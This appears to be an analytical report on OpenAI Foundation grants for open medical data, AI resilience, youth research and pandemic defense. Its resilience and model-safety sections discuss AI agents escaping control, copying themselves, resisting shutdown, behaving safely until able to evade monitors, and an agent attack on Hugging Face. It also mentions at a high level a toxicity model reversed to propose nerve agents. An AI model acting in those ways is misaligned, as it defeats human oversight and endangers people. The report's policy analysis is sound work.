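The precedent also relied on a large archive, which held roughly 170,000 structures by 2020. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, repeating that work would cost about $17 billion, and $125 million would pay for only 1,250 structures. The Foundation therefore needs problems that require far less data or where each measurement is far cheaper.

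Better AI might also reduce the need for new data. Mahajan and Trefethen accept that models can increasingly find hidden patterns in incomplete evidence, so some datasets that look essential today may prove unnecessary. But a model can't reliably recover information that nobody measured and that the rest of the data doesn't reflect.

### Who pays for data that everyone can use?

Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them. Economists call this a public goods problem. For example, a dataset that cost $10 million and was worth $1 million to each of 50 laboratories would produce $50 million of value. But any laboratory that paid for it alone would lose $9 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay.

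A company that can afford the data has a reason to keep it private. Recursion, a US company that uses AI to look for drugs, has released RxRx3, a set of cell images covering more than 17,000 genes. Recursion's *Accelerating AI Drug Discovery with Open Source Datasets* calls RxRx3 one of the largest public collections of its kind, yet it is less than 1% of the company's data.

Governments have often solved the problem by paying for the data, as they did for the Protein Data Bank. But the Federation of American Scientists finds that no mechanism exists to fund data collection at scale once researchers have shown that an idea for a dataset works. It proposes government awards of $10 million to $50 million for such collection. UNC's grant is within that range, so the Foundation is filling a funding gap that others had identified.

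Other funders are moving into the same field. In October 2026 Biohub, a research nonprofit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, announced a $1.8 billion effort to build open data for AI models of cells. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) lists more than $500 million over five years from the US Department of Energy and $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta. The $1.8 billion also seems to include more than $500 million that the government had already spent on existing datasets. If so, the new commitments total about $1.3 billion, roughly ten times the Foundation's $125 million.

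Biohub's effort supports the claim that one institution is not enough. Its head had already written in Time's *If AI can model cells, science can deliver cures* (2026) that "No one organization can do it alone." But the effort also shows that institutions can pool their money without the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's grants will add most where Biohub's partners are not already working. The three named projects seem to qualify, since none is mainly about modeling cells.

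### What the three projects will do

OpenADMET studies what happens to a drug inside the body. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. A molecule may work against its target in a dish and still fail as a drug because the gut does not absorb it, the liver destroys it within minutes or it poisons the heart. OpenADMET will measure these properties for many small molecules, publish the data and run blind competitions like CASP, in which teams predict results they have not seen. The competitions should show whose models work on unfamiliar molecules.

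James Fraser of UCSF, who sits on OpenADMET's governing board, said drug discovery is full of "universal problems" that no company or laboratory focused on one disease can solve alone. ADMET is an example, because a chemist working on malaria and a chemist working on cancer both need to know whether a molecule will damage the liver.

Mahajan and Trefethen overstate the case when they say that the 90% failure rate of drug candidates is "often" due to the difficulty of predicting how drugs are absorbed and move around the body. Many drugs, including several for Alzheimer's, reach the right place but do not help. If 30 of every 100 candidates failed because of ADMET problems and better models caught half of those before trials, companies would test 85 candidates and still get ten successes, so the success rate would rise only from 10% to about 12%. That would still save a lot of money, and chemists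 would also save time earlier, when they repeatedly adjust a molecule to improve these properties.

CTD Commons wants to publish the files of failed drugs. A Common Technical Document (CTD) is the dossier a company compiles for regulators, with animal safety tests, manufacturing details and results in people. CTD Commons also wants to publish letters to and from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only a small part of this material appears in scientific papers, and the FDA generally keeps the files of unapproved drugs confidential. If a company dropped a drug because it damaged dogs' livers, another company could spend years on a similar molecule before it found the same problem.

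Josh Morrison, who leads the project, runs 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that represents volunteers in medical studies. He said the information from failed efforts "should not go to waste". There is an ethical reason for this as well as a financial one, since people accept risks in trials partly so that others can learn from them.

Getting the files is the hard part, and the Foundation describes the project as a test of whether it is possible. *The Forgotten Files Project*, a similar proposal by Teslo, would use US bankruptcy law to build an open library from the FDA submissions of failed companies. A bankrupt company may have to sell its files to pay its creditors, so a charity could bid for them. Mahajan and Trefethen do not say whether CTD Commons will do this.

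UNC will use its grant to improve personal cancer vaccines. Mutations in a tumor produce abnormal proteins, and tumor cells display fragments of these proteins, called neoantigens, on their surface. A vaccine can train the immune system to attack cells that display them. To design a vaccine, scientists sequence the tumor's genes and use software to predict which neoantigens its cells will display. Some of those predictions are wrong, and a neoantigen that does appear may still provoke no immune response.

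The UNC team will study hundreds of tumors of several types, measuring the fragments on the surface and the strength of the patient's immune reaction. AI developers could then use the results to train and test models. If UNC studied 400 tumors, the grant would be $100,000 per tumor, a cost that helps explain why no such dataset exists.

A few hundred tumors is a small number for training an AI model, though each tumor displays thousands of fragments. A bigger worry is that people inherit different versions of the molecules that hold the fragments, and each version displays different fragments. If most of the patients had similar ancestry, the resulting vaccines might work less well for people of other ancestries.

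### Connected, scarce and direct data

Mahajan and Trefethen wrote that they were looking for three kinds of data, and that most datasets they fund will fit one or two of them. These categories are easiest to understand through the projects the Foundation has already chosen.

- **Connected data** follows biology across several steps. Most datasets capture only one, such as genes or symptoms. UNC's data is connected because it will link a tumor's mutations to the fragments on its surface and then to the immune response.
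- **Scarce data** is information that researchers badly need and can hardly get. The regulatory files that CTD Commons wants are scarce because companies and the FDA keep them private.
- **Direct data** measures the thing that matters instead of a stand-in for it. Mahajan and Trefethen call tumor sequencing "a proxy of reality", so UNC's measurements of the cell surface are direct.

The Foundation also wants every dataset to be widely accessible, with protection for patients' privacy.

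An imaginary proposal shows how an applicant or reviewer might use these criteria. A hospital asks for $12 million to study preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The hospital would take blood from 3,000 women at three points in pregnancy, examine their placentas after birth and record how the mothers and babies fared.

The data would be strong by the Foundation's standards, fully meeting two of the three criteria and partly meeting the third. It would be connected, because it would follow the same women from early blood samples to the outcome. It would be scarce, because hospitals usually throw placentas away and seldom store blood taken before symptoms appear. It would be only partly direct, because the team could not examine the placenta, where the disease is thought to begin, until after birth and would have to use blood as a proxy before then.

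The hospital could instead offer billing records from 500,000 births for a tenth of the price. That dataset would be far larger, but it would meet none of the criteria because many such records exist, they cover one step, and a billing code is only an indirect sign of disease.

A good reviewer would also ask whether the data could be used to answer a question, which the three criteria don't cover. About 5% of pregnancies involve preeclampsia, so the study would include roughly 150 cases. If the hospital held back a third of the women for a blind test, the test would include about 50 cases. If a model caught 80% of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. The hospital could triple the number of cases by recruiting women at high risk, but the results might not apply to other women. The reviewer might ask for a larger study or a simpler set of measurements.

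### How open data can fail

Patient privacy is hardest to protect when data includes genes. Nightingale, a US project that shares medical images with researchers, takes the usual precautions. It removes names, Social Security numbers and other identifiers, and admits only people doing verified nonprofit research who have signed an agreement, according to Tech Brew's *A 40 terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* (2022). But a genome is itself an identifier, and it also reveals something about the person's relatives. UNC has promised "de-identified public data", but if it put full gene sequences on an open website, it could never take them back. It would be safer to publish the measurements and make researchers apply for the sequences. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that data can meet the accepted standards for reuse without being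 open to everyone. The clearest sign of failure would be a researcher showing that they could identify a patient, but outsiders can judge UNC's access rules as soon as it publishes them.

Too much data protection also harms patients when it keeps a useful tool from being built. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who co-founded Nightingale and so have an interest in the argument, say the lack of accessible clinical data is a major barrier to medical AI. Their example is a tool to help emergency doctors test for heart attacks.

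The main danger for CTD Commons is that owners may refuse to release their files, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want to sell the drug later. *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Biohub's Alex Rives as saying of the effort to build open biology data that "we have to have some incentive for commercial players". Companies might also release only their least embarrassing failures, which would mislead later researchers about why drugs fail. A year from now, the number of complete files online would show how the project is going, especially if they include the letters from the FDA, while a library of heavily redacted summaries would be a bad sign.

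Some datasets attract few users because nobody can combine them with other data. Carr, writing for Biohub, recommends standard formats and consistent, machine-readable descriptions of how scientists made each measurement. The Federation of American Scientists suggests paying researchers in installments as they deposit data. That would discourage late or missing data but wouldn't ensure that the data are useful. OpenADMET's competitions are a better safeguard because they give people a reason to use the data immediately. Downloads are a weak measure of success. A better measure would be whether groups with no tie to the project use the data to make predictions that later experiments confirm.

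The upkeep of a dataset is easy to forget when a grant begins. At typical cloud prices of about two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 100 terabytes costs some $24,000 a year. Cloud companies often charge extra for downloads, and each complete copy could cost another $5,000 to $9,000, so a popular dataset would be much more expensive to run than one that few people download. Staff who correct errors and answer questions cost more still. The Protein Data Bank was available to train AlphaFold2 because funders had supported it for nearly 50 years. Broken links and unanswered error reports would eventually show that a dataset was being neglected, but a reviewer can ask at the start who will pay for upkeep after the grant ends.

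Some biological data could help people do harm. Tumor measurements pose little danger, but toxicity data poses more. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, reported that they had taken a model meant to steer drug designers away from toxic molecules and reversed it to seek them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them. OpenADMET's data needs care because information that helps drug designers avoid toxic molecules could also help someone design them. Data on dangerous viruses would need even more care. Misuse may not become visible until it is too late, so the best early evidence of careful handling would be a published rule on who reviews data before release and what they hold back. The US National Institutes of Health has long let researchers seek exemptions from its sharing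 policy on biosafety and security grounds. The Foundation also funds defenses against engineered diseases through a separate program.

### High-mortality and high-burden diseases

The Foundation has published much less about the third area of its medical work. In March, Taylor said it would help scientists find treatments for deadly or widespread diseases that attract too little funding, starting with a "focused workshop" for AI researchers and disease experts. AI might lower the cost and risk of developing new drugs for these diseases or finding new uses for old drugs.

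There is no public sign that the workshop took place. None of the ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page in early November mentioned it or any grants in this area. The Foundation may have held the workshop in private, as funders often do when they want frank advice. But in September, Mahajan and Trefethen described Public Data for Health as the second science program, so the third had not formally begun nearly six months after Taylor's announcement. The delay is a little surprising, since Trefethen had worked on neglected diseases for years.

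Through another program, the Foundation has committed $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, a group of US health organizations, to get more people cured of hepatitis C, a high-burden viral disease that damages the liver. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* presents this as the first partnership of the program that Makanju leads.

Pills cure more than 95% of patients who take them, usually within three months, but many people never get a diagnosis or drop out of care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*, the coalition aims to "at least double" cure rates within two years in eight states and localities, starting in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. It will use AI tools to find patients who have dropped out of care and to cut paperwork. It plans to work on HIV prevention and curable cancers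 later.

This is the most measurable promise in the Foundation's medical work, but the target depends on what "cure rate" means. If it is the share of all diagnosed patients who have been cured, the national figure is roughly a third, and doubling it would mean reaching two-thirds in two years. If it is the number of people cured each year, doubling it would be easier. Congress is considering a national hepatitis C program that could raise cure rates everywhere, so evaluators should compare the eight places with similar ones outside the initiative.

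Hepatitis C patients could benefit sooner from this grant than from any of the Foundation's science grants. But it does not fit Taylor's plan for the third area, because it delivers an existing cure, whereas Taylor had promised help with discovering and developing treatments. A grant to develop a new tuberculosis drug would fit the plan, but the Foundation does not appear to have announced any grant like that.

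## What AI resilience means, with grants for model safety and young people

The OpenAI Foundation runs medical programs to increase AI's benefits and the AI Resilience program to limit its harms. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads AI Resilience, explained its purpose in June 2026 and wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. Since then, the Foundation has said a lot about the idea of AI resilience but very little about who received the money.

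### Zaremba's definition

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba defined AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI". He uses "ecosystem" to mean many organizations doing different jobs, such as testing models, writing standards and spotting outbreaks. The aim is for society's ability to handle AI to grow as fast as AI does.

Alignment means making a model pursue what people intend, which is a narrower goal than resilience. A model that did what its user wanted would still help a swindler rob someone. An AI company can train its models to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious accounts and delay a release, but these measures cover only its own models, and the swindler can switch to another company's. Resilience also covers what happens afterward, such as whether the bank stops the transfer and whether the victim gets the money back.

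The Foundation's program also pays for alignment research, so it does not fully separate AI resilience from alignment. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but "only one part of the puzzle". The company does its own safety research, which the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees, while the Foundation's grants are for people outside the company.

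The program now covers biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and young people. Zaremba added cybersecurity in June and put young people last, though Taylor had listed them first in March. Taylor had written of making AI "safer by default", but Zaremba used stronger language, warning that models could "break out and behave in unpredictable ways, deceiving us". OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack seven weeks later.

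The boundary between resilience and the Foundation's work on jobs is less clear. Zaremba considers AI's economic effects part of resilience, but the Foundation runs a separate program for them because the problem is so large. Later job advertisements still list "the future of the economy" among the resilience team's subjects.

### Where the idea comes from

Zaremba did not cite earlier writing on resilience, but researchers had already been developing the idea. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments and companies relied too heavily on controlling which AI systems people build and who can use them. Such control gets harder as more developers learn to build powerful systems, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper also proposed adaptation, defined as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread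 to a given extent.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For example, a law might deter someone from forging a recording of a candidate and releasing it the night before an election. A quick way for newsrooms to check recordings could stop the forgery from spreading, and a procedure for rerunning a tainted vote would repair some of the damage.

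Under this definition, alignment research is not adaptation, because it changes the AI system instead of the society around it, so the Foundation's "resilience" is the broader term. The resemblance between the two terms is probably not a coincidence, since one of the paper's five authors, Lennart Heim, now works on the Foundation's resilience team as Director of AI Resources.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also made resilience central to their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adjust. Zaremba favors a similar remedy but thinks institutions have much less time, which makes his position harder to defend than theirs.

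### The argument from fire and electricity

Zaremba's case for the program has three steps:

1. Technologies that change all of society, such as fire and electricity, do serious harm as well as good.
2. People make them safe by surrounding them with layers of protection.
3. AI is a technology of this kind but is moving much faster, so people must build its protections while they are still developing it.

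The first step is hard to dispute. Fire warmed people and cooked their food, but it also burned down cities. Electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up.

Zaremba's second step is to describe how societies responded. They developed resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes to protect against fire. They made electricity safer with insulated wires, circuit breakers, the National Electrical Code and independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories. No single safeguard was enough, but together they made it safe for a child to flip a switch.

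This history supports Zaremba's view that safety takes many institutions. But engineers made electricity safer partly by changing the technology itself, with insulation and breakers. Zaremba is right that no such technology "ever made itself safe", since people did the work, but that does not mean protection comes mainly from outside the technology. The history of electricity supports alignment research as much as it supports hydrants and fire departments.

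The layers worked because fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, paid for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, and governments later required builders by law to follow the electrical code. The Foundation can pay for AI tests and draft standards, but it can't make other companies follow them.

Zaremba also names the printing press and the internet but does not explain how anyone made them safe. The internet is probably the closest of his examples to AI, and its record is not very reassuring. According to the FBI, people reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, more than 30 years after the web opened to the public. Zaremba's description of resilience as "a permanent discipline" fits that record better than his picture of electricity as a largely solved problem.

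The third step depends on speed. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in Manhattan in 1882. Underwriters Laboratories was founded in 1894 and the first national electrical code came in 1897, so the basic institutions took about 15 years. Zaremba says AI resilience has to develop in "a matter of years". He does not show that institutions can move that fast, and the people who wrote the electrical rules learned much of what they knew from accidents.

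### Fraud and permanent loss of control

Learning from accidents works for a wave of AI fraud. Suppose criminals copy people's voices and phone their parents to ask for money. The first victims lose money, but then banks can delay unusual transfers, phone companies can block suspicious calls and families can agree on a password. Governments can also spread the cost. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 each.

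Speed still matters. If losses were $1 billion in the first year and doubled every year, a defense that took three years to build would arrive after $7 billion of losses, and one that took five years would arrive after $31 billion. The faster defense would prevent $24 billion in losses, but society would recover in either case. Zaremba's argument is strongest for harms like this one.

It works much less well if people permanently lose control of an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself to computers they can't find and resists every attempt to shut it down. People may then have no chance to learn from the failure and try again. Unlike a fire, a capable AI system might also look for gaps in the safeguards against it, and could act safely until it expected to get past them.

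If three layers of protection each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 will get through all three. Out of a million attempted frauds, 1,000 would succeed, and banks could compensate the victims. But if AI systems made 1,000 serious attempts to escape control for good, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. The true risk could be higher, because a model that can evade one monitor can probably evade another like it.

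Zaremba replies that model safety, meant to secure "humanity's control of the models we create", is one of the program's four areas, and that people must build the protections alongside AI. He recognizes the danger but does not discuss what to do if the safety work isn't ready in time. The obvious alternative is to slow AI down, which the Foundation has some power to do because the SSC can halt the release of OpenAI's models. An essay about grants need not cover the SSC, but Zaremba treats the speed of AI as a given, even though OpenAI is one of the companies that set it.

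Resilience could still reduce the risk of losing control by helping people catch small failures before a large one. The attack on Hugging Face was one of these small failures. People stopped the agents, and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the attack. Well-secured servers and experienced outside investigators would make people more likely to catch the next escape early. But OpenAI staff missed the early signs of that attack, so warnings help only if someone understands them and has the authority to act.

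Bernardi and colleagues also applied adaptation to loss of control, but their example was organizations handing more and more decisions to AI. The analogy with electricity is reasonable for that gradual process, because organizations can stop partway and take some decisions back. For a sudden and permanent loss of control, prevention has to work the first time, so the Foundation would need to put much more weight on alignment and on its power over the company than on the layers outside it.

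### Grants for model safety

The OpenAI Foundation describes this area most fully in a job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. It wants to fund independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research so that people can trust AI systems with more consequential tasks.

Independent testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior in AI systems. They might tell an AI agent to repair a program without opening a certain file, leave a useful password in that file and count how often the agent takes it. They also use red-teaming, attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Standards would set out which tests a developer must run and what result is good enough. Otherwise each company can choose its own tests and decide whether it has passed.

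The research includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do if it were misaligned. For example, developers might have a weaker but more trusted model check everything a stronger one writes and send anything suspicious to a person. Control is similar to resilience because it prepares for the possibility that alignment may fail.

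The company has a separate plan for outside testing. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment in a secure environment on its premises. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that the pilot looked much more restrictive than that.

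Testers need access to unreleased models, which more funding would not give them. Most funders can only ask an AI company for access. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and has the right to approve its safety decisions, so it could press for good access to the company's models as well as pay for the tests. It does not appear to have announced any plan to do so. It is also unclear whether testers who take its money can remain independent.

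Even a modest amount would matter in so small a field. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Trefethen's former employer. If the Foundation divided its $130 million into four equal shares, model safety would get $32.5 million, a little less than that grant. The company itself gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and says its contribution helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind so far.

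The Foundation also wants to give grantees AI to work with. According to another of its job advertisements, *Program Officer, AI Resources*, this could include computing power and access to models, some of it through the company. The idea is that "increasingly capable AI can be directed at the challenges it creates". The Foundation has not yet worked out when this would do more good than cash.

AI help is most useful where people can check the result. If a model finds a way to trick another model into leaking a password, researchers can test whether it works. They could find it much harder to tell whether a model proposing a new alignment method has made a subtle mistake or is itself misaligned. So the Foundation should not assume that AI will speed up all safety research equally.

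In its advertisement for a model safety officer, the Foundation calls for a "founding grantmaker" to investigate proposals, make recommendations to the board and find people to start new organizations. It still listed the job as open on 25 November, eight months after Taylor's announcement. Zaremba, Heim and others can choose grants in the meantime, but without a specialist, the Foundation is less likely to have made many model safety grants.

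### What is known about AI and young people

Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would begin in this area by funding independent research into where AI supports young people's development, what risks it creates and how much depends on the setting. The findings would then inform AI product standards and the decisions schools and families make. Starting with research is sensible because young people already use chatbots widely and good evidence on the effects is scarce. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used one every day.

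*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) reports one of the best experiments so far, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes to practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints, or with only their books and notes. The students then took an exam without AI.

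| Group | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot probably used it to get answers instead of working out the problems. The tutoring version avoided most of this harm, which suggests that design matters a lot. But its large advantage during practice did not lead to better exam results, so the experiment does not show that students learned more with it. The experiment covered a few sessions in one subject, and models have improved greatly since the study in 2023.

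Evidence on chatbots and emotional health is weaker. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. But the participants chose how long to talk to it, so people who were already lonely may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and all the participants were adults.

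Some of the most serious concerns come from individual cases. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Such cases can reveal a dangerous failure in a product, which a company should fix without waiting for a large study. But they can't show how often chatbots harm young people or help someone who has nobody else to ask.

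The Foundation could fund the missing research. Researchers could ask half of a group of teenagers to stop using chatbots for personal conversations for several months, then compare their loneliness with that of the others. For an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation), they would need about 1,570 teenagers in each half. At an assumed $500 per person, the trial would cost around $1.6 million. Organizing the trial would be harder than funding it, because many teenagers would not follow the rules and the products might change before it ended.

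The company's own spending on this subject is separate from the Foundation's, though the two are easy to confuse. In November the company promised $2 million to a research network on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish even negative or inconclusive results, a good condition that the Foundation could copy. The company did not name the teams or give a timetable.

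It has also run two smaller programs. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications. Split equally among all the applications, that would have been at most $2,000 each, so researchers wanted to do far more of this work than the company was willing to fund. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) offered €500,000 to charities and research organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The three programs total roughly $4.5 million, and there is no sign that any of it is part of the Foundation's $130 million.

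### Who received the $130 million?

Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalize" the grants and would share them publicly soon. Altman posted about them on 1 June. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) was less cautious and treated the money as already committed. Neither Zaremba nor Altman appears to have named a recipient or given the amount for any of the four areas.

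Six months later, the Foundation does not seem to have published a list. The only recipient of a resilience grant to have publicly identified itself is SecureBio, a nonprofit that received $17.2 million to detect new diseases faster. It announced the grant no earlier than late July and did not say whether the money came from the June round. If the money did come from that round, it would make up about 13% of the total, and the recipients of at least $113 million would still be unknown.

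| Area | Part of the March plan? | Aim stated in June | Known recipients by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Yes | Help prevent engineered pandemics | SecureBio, $17.2 million, possibly from another round |
| Cybersecurity | No | Protect critical systems | None |
| Model safety | Yes | Keep models under human control | None |
| Young people | Yes | Understand how AI affects them | None |

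The Foundation may have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A group that protects hospitals from hackers might not want to reveal which ones are still vulnerable, and contracts can take months to sign. But those reasons hardly apply to a university studying teenagers and chatbots or a laboratory that tests AI models. The Foundation has also been much more open elsewhere. In October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million from its fund for local groups.

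In December, 凤凰网 reported that the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants. That total probably includes most of the $130 million, but the report did not break it down by program. In its general call for job applicants, the Foundation listed detecting biological threats among the work it was already supporting, but not model safety, cybersecurity or young people. It was giving examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that those areas are further behind.

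Without a list of grants, nobody outside the Foundation can tell whether the program follows Zaremba's reasoning. If he is right that the danger includes losing control of AI, model safety should get a large share of the money. Based on what the Foundation has published, model safety could have received $60 million of the $130 million or almost nothing.

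## Grants against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks

Outsiders can so far confirm only one grant from the AI Resilience program's work on biological threats and cybersecurity, and it is for biosecurity. The company runs a much larger cybersecurity program, also worth $1 billion, that is easy to mistake for the Foundation's pledge.

### Why prepare for any germ?

A pathogen-agnostic defense works regardless of the germ. A good mask, for example, filters out particles that carry a virus nobody has seen before, while a smallpox vaccine protects only against smallpox and its close relatives. Zaremba gives priority to pathogen-agnostic defenses because attackers could use AI to create "a wide range of biological threats". An attacker can also look up which vaccines a government has stockpiled and choose a pathogen they don't cover, which doesn't happen in a natural outbreak.

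These defenses also help against ordinary diseases, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes. But a specific tool usually works better against a known threat. For example, two doses of measles vaccine prevent about 97% of cases, more than any mask could.

The evidence on how far AI helps untrained people in biology is mixed. SecureBio, the nonprofit that received the confirmed grant, reports that the leading AI models now score higher than every human expert it has tested, even on questions in the expert's own field. But laboratory work also takes practical skill. In a 2025 trial, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either AI models or only the internet, and had them attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five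 individual tasks, though this could have been due to chance.

Today's models are much more capable than the ones in that trial, so the trial is weak evidence that current models give little help. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a new project on how well models' test scores track real laboratory ability. The OpenAI Foundation has good reason not to wait for the results, because defenses take years to build.

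### The layers of defense

**Screening DNA orders.** Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A careful company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is and has a specialist review anything suspicious. This costs little per order and could stop an attack before it starts. The members of the industry's main screening group say they have about 80% of the world's capacity, but an attacker would look for a seller outside the group.

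Screening can also fail at companies that do it. In a 2023 test, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for harmless pieces of a dangerous virus to 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Screening relies on lists of known threats, so it depends more than the other layers on knowing the pathogen in advance. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

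Metagenomic sequencing of wastewater can help find unknown outbreaks. A standard wastewater test looks for one chosen germ, while metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. Software then searches the results for signs of a threat, such as a sequence that appears engineered. One sewage sample can cover many thousands of people, including those who feel well and have not seen a doctor.

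**Protective equipment.** US safety regulators assume that a well-fitted reusable respirator cuts the particles a person inhales by 90%. If each one cost $30, respirators for 10 million workers in hospitals, power, water and food would cost $300 million. Coefficient Giving has funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiles for such workers.

People who own masks do not always wear them. In a trial of about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, researchers promoted cloth and surgical masks in some villages. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed COVID-19 cases with symptoms fell by about 9%. Respirators filter better than those masks, but people need to have them when an outbreak starts and know how to use them.

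**Cleaner indoor air.** Ventilation and filters remove germs from the air, and ultraviolet light can inactivate them. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, barely penetrates skin, so it can stay on while people are in the room. In a room-sized test chamber, it cut airborne bacteria by about 98%.

It is less certain whether cleaner air prevents much illness. A trial of an older type of ultraviolet device in four Australian care homes found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been due to chance. Residents may also have caught infections in rooms without the devices. Far-UVC also produces ozone, which irritates the lungs. Longview Philanthropy, another funder in this field, notes that monitoring ozone accurately enough may currently be too expensive. Researchers are still studying whether far-UVC is safe for the eyes.

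**Vaccines and drugs.** Most vaccines work against only one germ, but a manufacturer can use the same method to make many different vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, then took about 11 months to test it and win US authorization. Governments and drug companies have since set a goal of 100 days for a new vaccine. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every four days would grow from one infection to more than 33 million, so the other layers have to slow the spread until a vaccine is ready.

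Masks and cleaner air don't have to be perfect to make an outbreak shrink. If each infected person infects two others, the outbreak grows. If masks and cleaner air each prevent 30% of those infections, the number falls to 0.98 (2 × 0.7 × 0.7) and the outbreak slowly shrinks. For a disease as contagious as measles, the same two measures would be far too weak.

### The $17.2 million grant for early warning

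SecureBio's grant from the Foundation pays for metagenomic sequencing of wastewater and nasal swabs. The main aim is to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three within a year. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from practical changes, such as moving samples faster, automating their preparation and analyzing the data on more computers at once. It will also start collecting nasal swabs in three more cities.

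A worked example shows what earlier warning is worth. If infections double every four days, a system that can detect an outbreak at a tenth of the usual size gains about 13 days:

log₂(10) × 4 days = 3.32 × 4 days ≈ 13 days

SecureBio's faster results would gain 11 days, almost as much. If 10,000 people have been infected when the laboratory collects a sample with enough virus to detect, about 17,000 would have been infected after three days and about 113,000 after fourteen.

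Speed is a sensible place to start because detecting smaller outbreaks is harder to pay for. SecureBio plans to sequence an average of 80 billion read pairs a week, each a short piece of genetic material read from both ends. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has processed far fewer because of the cost of supplies. With 80 samples, each would get about a billion read pairs. If a new virus accounted for one in every 100 million, the sample would contain about ten read pairs from it, which software might flag. If the virus were a tenth as common, there would be only about one, and the laboratory would need roughly ten times as much sequencing to have the same chance of detecting it.

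The extra days help only if health officials act, and they may hesitate to act on an unfamiliar sequence in sewage when no hospital has reported an unusual illness. The grant does not pay for their response. SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take "significantly more money and effort". It hopes to show other funders that fast detection works and how much a full system would cost.

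A $17.2 million grant is large for this field. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 grants totaling over $260 million, an average of less than $2 million each.

Better defenses could tempt AI companies to relax their own safeguards, or give them an excuse to. This grant should do little to tempt a company that thinks clearly about the risk, because early warning does not prevent an attack and covers only some kinds. The excuse is a more realistic worry, since a company can publicly cite a grant even if the grant has not reduced the danger much.

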